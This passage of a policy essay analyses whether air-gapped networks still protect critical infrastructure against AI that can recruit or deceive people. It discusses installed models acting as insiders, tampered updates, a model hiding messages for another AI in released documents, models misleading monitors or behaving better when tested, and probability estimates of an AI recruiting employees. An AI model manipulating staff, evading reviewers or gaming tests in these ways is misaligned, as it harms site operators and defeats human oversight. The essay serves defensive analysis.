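Calling AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from human ones also goes too far. Unlike an employee, a model can't carry a disk out of the building or meet a foreign officer in a restaurant. The organisation can also record everything a model writes, and delete the model. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones because they will learn better how to avoid detection. That is plausible for a very capable model, and Mythos 5's reasoning did mislead one of Anthropic's monitors. But an organisation can rerun a model a hundred times from the same starting point to see how often it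 makes a particular decision, which it can't do with an employee.

The comparison with people understates the danger in another respect. Employees differ, so one corrupt analyst reveals little about their colleagues. But every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. If one copy would sabotage a task under certain conditions, the others probably would too, and thousands of people may be relying on them.

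Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, put speed first in its AI strategy memo (2026), writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't explain in the memo how he compared the two, and which risk is greater could easily differ between a model that summarises reports and one that helps choose targets.

### What an installed model can and cannot do

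An installed model already meets several of the six conditions for an attack through a person. It is past the site controls, and staff bring it questions, so it does not have to find or reach them. If it can run commands, it also sees the results at once and can correct its mistakes. The agents at Hugging Face did this, but Stuxnet had no way to. Being able to correct mistakes makes unfamiliar equipment much less of an obstacle.

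A model inside a classified network can affect only the systems it can reach. A model on a planning network has no connection to a weapon's control computer or a reactor's safety system if those are isolated from that network. It would need an engineer to carry code to those systems. If the model's job included writing software for them, the engineer might carry over faulty code without suspicion as part of ordinary work, and the model would need no cover story.

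Daily contact would also give an installed model time to influence people. In experiments, the effect of a single conversation with an AI mostly faded, but an installed model could return to a subject whenever a user brought it up again. It would know what each person worked on and perhaps what they complained about. Asking someone outright to break a rule would be risky, because US agencies monitor what users do on classified networks and would have a record of the request. Giving slightly bad advice would be less risky, because it would be much harder to tell from a mistake.

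A copy of an AI model on an isolated network can't by itself communicate with copies outside. The copies share weights but not memories. If an AI on the internet requested a document from the network, the copy inside would not receive the request, and could not send the document if it did. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a court in April that it cannot see its models or shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them. An outside copy of Claude would have no better access than Anthropic does.

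Two copies of a model might still act alike without communicating, because training gave them the same tendencies. Someone could also tamper with a model before delivery so that it misbehaved when given a certain kind of file or task. The target's own staff would then install the tampered model. The attacker could not direct it afterwards but, unlike Stuxnet's developers, could leave it to work out some of the details once it was installed.

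The isolation also makes the model harder to supervise. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its own models, but a developer can't do this for an installed copy it can't see, so the department or its contractor would have to do it.

### Model updates as deliveries

The US government has argued in court that Anthropic might disrupt military operations by cutting off Claude or sending harmful updates. Ramasamy, an Anthropic manager who set up the team that supplies national security customers, replied that Claude runs on an "air-gapped" system managed by a contractor, according to AI Chief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. Ramasamy said that Anthropic's staff can't log in to change the model, and that any update needs approval from both the government and the cloud provider, AI News reports.

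A federal judge later ruled against the government. The *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) notes that officials kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". The case was about whether the government had unlawfully punished the company, so the judge did not decide whether a different supplier, or someone who had broken into one, could get a harmful update approved.

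Before approving an update, people can check its digital signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer sent, and scan the software around the model for known malware. Neither check shows how the model will behave. Nobody can work that out by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model, so the approvers have to rely on tests. Axios reports that the Pentagon can test models before it deploys them, but a model might recognise a test and behave better than usual, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done in the blackmail experiments.

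Hegseth's memo also leaves testers little time, because it calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. If four developers each released a model every three months, the department would have to test 16 a year, each within a month. Testing has taken longer than that even for GenAI.mil, a less sensitive system, which ChatGPT reached in August only after "months of security testing", according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

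Refusing updates isn't a safe alternative, because the old model keeps its faults. In June President Trump ordered agencies to make sure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This protects against interference by a supplier, but it also prevents a developer who discovers dangerous behaviour in a model from correcting the installed copies until an official agrees. Repairs for the flaws that Mythos found in classified systems can also be delayed, because somebody has to carry each one into an isolated network.

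### Results that leave the network

Staff will also want to move some of a model's work off the classified network. An analyst might need to send a summary written on a secret network to colleagues on an unclassified one, and somebody has to decide whether it can be released. The most likely failure is an accident, such as a summary that includes a secret from a document the model read. Pistillo and colleagues list such "spills" among the risks from models that simply make mistakes.

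A model might also use an approved document to pass information out on purpose. A reviewer looks for secrets that a person would recognise and could miss a message worded for another AI. This is much more speculative. The outside AI would have to see the document and recognise the message in it, and any reply would have to come in through another approved transfer. Exchanging information this way would be even slower than using malware that waits for a USB drive.

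Reviewers will have more to check as models produce more text, and the department wants data to move faster. In his memo, Hegseth asks officials to speed up access to data across networks with different classification levels, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the department also announced a pilot programme in October that will use AI to manage classification itself. According to the memo behind the programme, outdated classification and declassification procedures are to blame for "dysfunction".

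An AI may well catch secrets that a tired reviewer would miss. But if the same model writes a document and advises on whether to release it, a fault in the model could affect both steps. The department could reduce this risk by having one company's model check another's, since it now has several suppliers. The official who signs the release would still need enough time to read the document and disagree with the model.

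## What network isolation still protects against when people can be recruited

An AI installed on an isolated network does not have to get in, but an AI outside still has to meet all six conditions for an attack through a person. The table compares how far the attackers got in five of the cases.

| Condition | Natanz, 2007 | GoldenJackal, 2019 | Tesla offer, 2020 | Russia's and Iran's recruits | British test agent, 2026 |
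|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a person with access | Yes | Yes, unwitting staff | Yes | Rarely | No, wrong people |
| Reach that person | Yes | Through an infected computer | Yes | Yes, by messaging app | Yes |
| Win their cooperation | Yes | Not needed | No | Often | No |
| Get past site controls | Yes | Yes | Never tried | Rarely tried | Does not apply |
| Payload works unaided | Yes | Yes, for spying | Never tried | Never tried | Ran once, gained nothing |
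| Avoid discovery | Until 2010 | For years | No | Often long enough | No |

Only the Natanz and GoldenJackal attacks got into air-gapped systems, and there is no sign that either used AI. The British test agent, the only autonomous AI in the table, reached people but got no further. Tesla's network was not isolated, so that case is evidence only about bribery.

Recruitment was quick and cheap when the recruits had no special access, but the operation at Natanz took years. Iran came closest to getting both speed and access, through the student who brought in a soldier. But filming a base is much easier than getting code onto a particular machine there.

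### Could a persuasive enough AI get past any air gap?

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people should not rely on physical isolation to contain an AI far cleverer than they are. He expected such an AI to be extremely good at manipulating people, and someone has to communicate with it for it to be useful. Bostrom was writing about an AI inside an isolated system, but his reasoning also applies to an AI trying to get code into one. As long as the system needs updates and repairs, some people must be allowed to cross the gap, and the AI needs to manipulate only one of them.

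Experiments on current models can't settle this, because Bostrom had much more capable ones in mind. Such an AI could use far subtler methods than bribery. It might run a software firm that served the site honestly for years, then get in through a delivery the staff had no reason to question, without anyone agreeing to do anything wrong.

How much network isolation still protects against an AI that can recruit people depends largely on whether persuasion keeps improving as AI becomes more intelligent. Simply assuming that an AI could persuade anyone would mean assuming that isolation fails. AI's lead over champion debaters vanished when researchers limited how much it could write, which suggests that the listener's attention limits what one conversation can achieve. This result is weaker evidence about a relationship that lasts for years. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence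 in the Age of AGI*, warn against imagining AIs that are "certain to be capable of anything", although they think people more often underrate AI.

Even an AI that could persuade anyone would need to find someone with the right access and supply a payload that worked on equipment it had never seen. But very strong persuasion would also make some of the other conditions easier to meet, because a fully committed insider could help a lot with the payload by describing the equipment, reporting what went wrong and trying again.

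### Slow, local and exposed work

Many security practitioners think isolation is worth having despite its flaws. Oren Falkowitz, the former NSA hacker who called manipulating people the best way into an air-gapped network, also told The Cipher Brief that air gaps "can make life hard for hackers" and that operators shouldn't abandon them. The article cites a breach of Singapore's defence ministry in which the attackers reached only unclassified networks because they couldn't get into the air-gapped ones holding more sensitive information.

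Network isolation still forces an attacker to rely on someone who is physically present, whom police can arrest and who may leave the payload for investigators to recover. An attacker working online can try a thousand targets remotely and move on when attempts fail. AI mostly speeds up the online work. If an operation needed two years to write the code and another two to gain access, and AI cut the coding to a week, the operation would still take about two years.

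Many practitioners think people worried about AI overlook such obstacles. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who objects to the "magical thinking" that an AI able to hack everything could therefore control everything. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote on social media that there is "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need specialised supercomputers found only in data centres.

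Tait was answering a claim that nobody could unplug such a model, but the point also applies to recruitment. If an autonomous AI needs two years to win an engineer's trust, it has to keep running that long on computers that its developer or another company controls, and somebody could notice at any time. A state that ran the AI in its own data centre would not have this problem.

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of isolation. Goldstein and Salib argue on the website Lawfare that even a very advanced AI might fail to disable a nuclear arsenal, partly because the weapons "are not networked" and nobody can hack them directly. The basic technology is also old, and the first bombs contained no computing equipment. But they concede that an AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. This exception is serious because nuclear weapons don't deter anyone if the order to use them can't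 get through.

Goldstein and Salib don't discuss recruiting the people who look after the weapons. American warheads are spread across submarines, missile silos and bomber bases, so an attacker who wanted to disable the arsenal this way would need to recruit people in many places at once. If one person reported an attempt to recruit them, all of those places could be put on alert.

### When the cable is gone but the USB drives remain

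A controls engineer writing in Communications of the ACM called the air gap a "fairy tale" that industry should give up. He cited Sean McGurk, a former US homeland security official, who said that hundreds of assessments of private companies had never found an industrial control network fully separate from the company's other networks. The control networks had 11 direct connections to the others on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

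McGurk's figures are evidence that companies rarely have the isolation they think they have, but not that a real air gap fails. The engineer conceded that reactor controls at nuclear plants might be truly isolated. His better argument is that an isolated system still needs patches, new settings and recipes for new products. These have to arrive on a USB drive or a laptop, which is harder for the company to manage and "just as easy to infect".

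Power Magazine reports that isolated networks at nuclear plants still depend on such deliveries, including contractors' own equipment. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *The Air Gap Myth and Reality* notes that anyone with physical access could also undo the isolation by hiding a small device with a mobile SIM card in the equipment.

The known cases best fit the view that isolation protects a system only if its operators also control people and removable media. At Natanz and at the embassy that GoldenJackal attacked, the attackers got in through what people carried inside rather than across the network barrier. A connected site has the same trouble with USB drives and employees and can also be attacked remotely, so these cases don't support some critics' view that systems shouldn't be isolated at all.

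### An invented example with fifty employees

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI has contact details for 50 employees of an isolated site. Each has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to help and a 10 per cent chance of reporting the approach, and each decides independently.

If the AI writes to all 50 at once, there is a 39.5 per cent chance that at least one agrees (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one reports it (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The chance that somebody agrees and nobody reports it is about 0.2 per cent (0.9⁵⁰ − 0.89⁵⁰). To succeed, the AI would almost always need the security office to respond too slowly or to miss the person who agreed.

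The AI could instead approach people one at a time. If the first report ends the attempt, the AI has about a 9 per cent chance of finding someone who agrees before anyone reports it: 0.01 ÷ 0.11 × (1 − 0.89⁵⁰). A longer list of employees would barely raise this chance, which depends mostly on the ratio of people who would agree to people who would report. The chance would rise to 16 per cent if the reporting rate fell to 5 per cent, and drop to just under 5 per cent if the reporting rate doubled to 20 per cent.

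If the attacker needs someone at each of five such sites, the chance that all five attempts succeed is about 6 in a million. That chance depends heavily on how persuasive the AI is. If each employee had a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the AI would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at any given site. Its chance of succeeding at all five would be about 3 per cent, roughly 5,000 times higher than before.

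An attacker who needs only one of the five, and doesn't care which, has a much better chance of success. Even at the original 1 per cent, the chance of finding a willing person is about 38 per cent. Isolation therefore protects much better against an attempt to disable a whole arsenal than against an attempt to damage any one power station.

The tiny figure for five sites also assumes that they have nothing in common. If one company maintains the control systems at all of them, the AI may need to recruit only one of its technicians. The chance then goes back to about 9 per cent, using the same invented rates. The AI might not need to recruit anyone if it could tamper with an update that the company's staff then delivered.

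A recent breach at one supplier could help attackers target many sites at once. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control equipment to water utilities. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs says the files include system designs and individual customers' configurations, and that an AI model without safeguards could use them to write attack tools for that equipment. This would help with the payload, which took the Natanz attackers years to develop.

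Links between sites can also help the defenders. If the first site to receive a report warned the other four, the five attempts would not be independent, and the AI's chances would be lower than calculated.

A recruit who agrees still has to get the item past the guards, and the payload has to work. If each of these steps had a 50 per cent chance of success, the 9 per cent at one site would fall to about 2 per cent. The recruit might also back out or, like the Tesla employee, be working with the FBI.

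### Vetting and the two-person rule

Nuclear plants have some of the most detailed public rules on insiders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022) explains how US operators can comply. Operators check people's criminal records before giving them unescorted access, test staff for drugs and alcohol, and watch for "subtle changes" in behaviour afterwards. The rules require "high assurance" that these people are trustworthy, but the commission says in a footnote that it treats this as equivalent to "reasonable assurance".

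Vetting mainly makes it harder to win someone's cooperation. Continued observation may also expose a recruit before they act. The guide advises operators to consider sabotage and also smaller steps, such as an employee photographing security systems or learning when shifts change. An AI might well ask a new recruit to do something like this first.

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security at Harvard and Stanford, collected failures of measures against insiders in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem or that colleagues will act on warning signs. One of their cases is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 after colleagues had seen many signs of his extremism. Four months after the guide came out, someone drained the oil from the turbine at the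 Belgian reactor Doel 4, which shut the reactor down for about four months. Investigators suspected an insider but never publicly identified one. Both cases are evidence that an organisation can easily miss a dangerous employee, but neither is known to have involved an outside recruiter, so they don't show how easily an AI could find such a person.

Vetting protects even less against deception, because it screens for untrustworthy people and a trustworthy engineer can load a false update in good faith. Bunn and Sagan give a related warning against worrying only about employees who mean harm.

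Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must take part in a sensitive action, so an AI would have to recruit both. At the invented rate of 1 per cent each, the chance that two particular employees both agree is 1 in 10,000 if they decide independently. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends the rule in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020). The US nuclear regulator says it took that guide into account when writing its own.

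The calculation again assumes that the two people decide independently, but colleagues often don't. In the lawsuit over the Coinbase breach, one TaskUs employee allegedly recruited her supervisors. Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that insiders won't conspire, and discuss the murder of India's prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 by two of her own bodyguards. A convincing work order could deceive both people as easily as one, unless the second person checks it separately, for example by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. The rule also fails if the second person gets used to signing without looking.

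The US nuclear rules may soon change. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed replacing prescriptive security requirements with a performance-based framework, under which operators would have to achieve a result but could choose more of the methods (*NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*). The commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) lists efficiency changes to drug and alcohol testing among the main provisions.

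The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposed changes would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" their protection to save money. The group is mainly concerned about terrorist attack. The risk of recruitment by an AI would depend heavily on whether operators kept monitoring employees after hiring them, since an AI may start writing to someone long after their background check.

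### Media checks, data diodes and reporting

Checks on removable media make it harder to bring malware into an isolated network, whether or not the person carrying it knows it is there. Before staff plug a drive into the network, they scan it on a separate machine, sometimes called a "sheep dip". The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), advice that Australia's cyber intelligence agency wrote with partners in other countries, warns that these scanning machines may miss updates when a site is isolated. Scanners are also best at recognising malware that someone has already found, so they could miss new code that an AI wrote for a single target.

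A site can rely less on scanning if it allows only its own numbered drives or lets machines run only approved programs. Neither measure helps much if the supplier has approved the harmful file, which might happen if an attacker tampered with an update before the supplier signed it.

Data diodes mainly make it harder for a payload to work, because an outward-pointing diode blocks new commands to code already inside. The diode also lets readings leave the site without anyone carrying a drive out, so fewer drives come back in. Unlike a full air gap, though, it might let an attacker who controlled an office computer see from the outgoing readings whether the payload had worked.

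Diodes can also cause trouble for operators, because many programs wait for a reply before sending more data, and a diode blocks the reply. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can harm a plant's operation in this way, and advises operators to get expert help. Staff tired of a link that keeps failing might be tempted to bypass the diode with an ordinary cable.

The cases support easy reporting more than any other measure, because reports stopped or helped stop two of the attempts. The Tesla employee reported the approach to his company, and a GitHub user's public warning exposed the British test agent's code. In the invented example, doubling the reporting rate roughly halved the AI's chance of success. A site could try to raise the rate by giving staff one number to call and by not punishing people who had already replied to the stranger or accepted a small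 payment. Not punishing them matters because a recruiter who starts with harmless paid work is counting on the employee being too embarrassed or frightened to report it later.

However, people sometimes keep quiet, as happened before the Leyton fire. An employee who doesn't know their drive is infected also can't report it.

### The attacks on Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers disrupted the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that the town of Braham's water plant went offline and the town asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and ran them by hand. State officials said the incidents had similar timing,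 methods of access and types of equipment, so a calculation that treated the systems as independent would have been badly wrong.

In an alert on 30 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) described attackers who reached programmable logic controllers over the internet. They changed the passwords to lock out the operators and disconnected the controllers by changing their network addresses. They did not need to recruit anyone to do this. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the agency counted more than 100 exposed water systems attacked that month, in at least 12 states. Most often the controller was connected directly to a cellular modem.

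CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, but its alert mentions boil-water notices. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) adds that the FBI reported pressure loss and flooding. Groups linked to Iran claimed the Minnesota attack, and the security firm Tenable also suspects them, but the authorities had not named a culprit in their alerts.

CISA warned that even well-run utilities should check for undocumented modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed. Someone who installs a modem to check a pump from home is an insider who has ended the site's isolation without meaning any harm. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that on 17 November, after such warnings, the security firm Securin could still find 791 controllers of a single model online.

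A real air gap would have stopped the remote attacks CISA described. As long as so many systems are connected, an attacker who only wants to disrupt some town's water has little reason to recruit an employee. If utilities disconnect their controllers, attackers who persist will need another way in, and recruitment may become more attractive. Recruiting people would still be a harder way to attack 30 towns in two days.

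### Advice to disconnect, and what it costs

In its alert, CISA tells utilities to take controllers off the internet as soon as possible, but it doesn't call for an air gap. It advises that staff who need remote access connect through a gateway or a VPN (an encrypted link). This closes the route the July attackers used but still relies on software to keep attackers out.

*CI Fortify*, published on 28 July, goes further, describing physical isolation as the most effective protection. It asks operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from everything else and keep them running. They should be able to do this for three months, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia's critical infrastructure*. In the example, an invented electricity company disconnects in stages as the danger grows, starting with remote workers and ending with complete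 isolation. The Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the developments that make such preparation necessary.

An operator who disconnects only when a crisis begins may be too late. The guide itself says that states break into infrastructure early to prepare for later attacks. Code already inside could wait for a set date, and the attackers might have tested it before the network was disconnected. Disconnecting would at least stop them from sending it new commands.

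Isolation has considerable drawbacks. Staff have to do by hand what connected systems did automatically, outsiders can see less of what is happening on the network, and updates arrive late. *CI Fortify* acknowledges that full isolation may be impossible for an operator with sites spread over a large area. Small utilities may struggle most. Tenable says they typically have tight budgets and no security staff for their control systems, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026).

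Late updates are especially risky if an attacker can recruit people, because code that someone brings in can exploit old flaws, as it did at Natanz. SC Media reports that five US agencies have warned of attackers using AI to write working attack scripts for Siemens S7 controllers. Isolation can therefore make malicious code harder to deliver, though it can make that code easier to write if the site neglects its updates. But an attacker could also tamper with any update the site brings in.

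Engineers can solve part of this problem by making the worst outcomes impossible for any computer to cause. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson describes work at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory to find the functions that must not fail and put their most catastrophic failures "out of digital reach", without disconnecting everything. For example, a spring-loaded valve opens at a certain pressure whatever the software commands. A recruited insider could still sabotage the valve by hand, but an AI could not do it with code alone.

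### Vaughan's proposal

Erik Vaughan, a technology entrepreneur, wants to isolate only systems whose takeover could endanger many lives. In a keynote speech reported by the Czech magazine Computertrends, he listed power grid control, drinking water and sewage treatment, national payment settlement, air traffic control, emergency dispatch, and weapons command.

Vaughan proposes that nothing be allowed to enter these systems from outside and that nobody be allowed to install AI inside them. The systems would communicate over private lines, with data diodes wherever information has to leave. An AI outside could read data that came through a diode, but it could not operate a valve or change a setting. Vaughan argues that limiting what AI can reach is an engineering problem people already know how to solve, whereas making AI trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline.

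Vaughan accepts that isolation would not have saved Natanz from an intelligence service with an agent inside. In his view it protects against software, because an attack that a machine might otherwise carry out by chance then needs a person, a plan and someone physically there. This is a fair description, but an AI can now make plans and hire people, so the protection depends on how hard it is to find someone with access and get them to act. Vaughan's two rules don't make that harder. An operator who adopted them would still need vetting, media checks and a second person at the keyboard.

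Banning AI inside the network would avoid the dangers of an installed model, but defenders could then use AI to look for flaws only in a copy of the software kept outside. The ban also would not stop an outside AI from influencing the isolated system through a person. If the AI recommends a new setting and an engineer types it in, nobody has broken the ban or the isolation rule. The engineer would need the time and knowledge to reject bad advice.

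Vaughan's answer to complaints about inconvenience is less convincing. He cites the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which stopped fuel deliveries in the eastern United States although it hit the billing system, not the pipeline's controls. He concludes that operators should draw the boundary around equipment that could cause physical harm. But isolating the pipeline's controls would not have kept the fuel flowing, because the company stopped deliveries after losing its billing system, which Vaughan would leave connected.

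He is right that many operators overestimate how isolated their systems currently are. He cites a CISA report on election systems in which the air gap was often just an assumption, and testers took full control of networks within hours or days. He also says an operator can disconnect a cable without anyone else's consent. That is true, but a water utility without security staff may not know where all its modems are.

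Others want to isolate the AI as well as its possible targets. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports on an open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories want developers and testers to keep models that can carry out cyberattacks off the internet by default. They also propose an international body to set containment standards, and a public record of containment failures.

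A model tested on an isolated network could not write to a power station's employees or hire anyone online. Isolation would do little about models that a state or a criminal group runs for itself. The people most exposed to persuasion by an isolated model would be its testers, who read its answers and decide what to carry out of the room.
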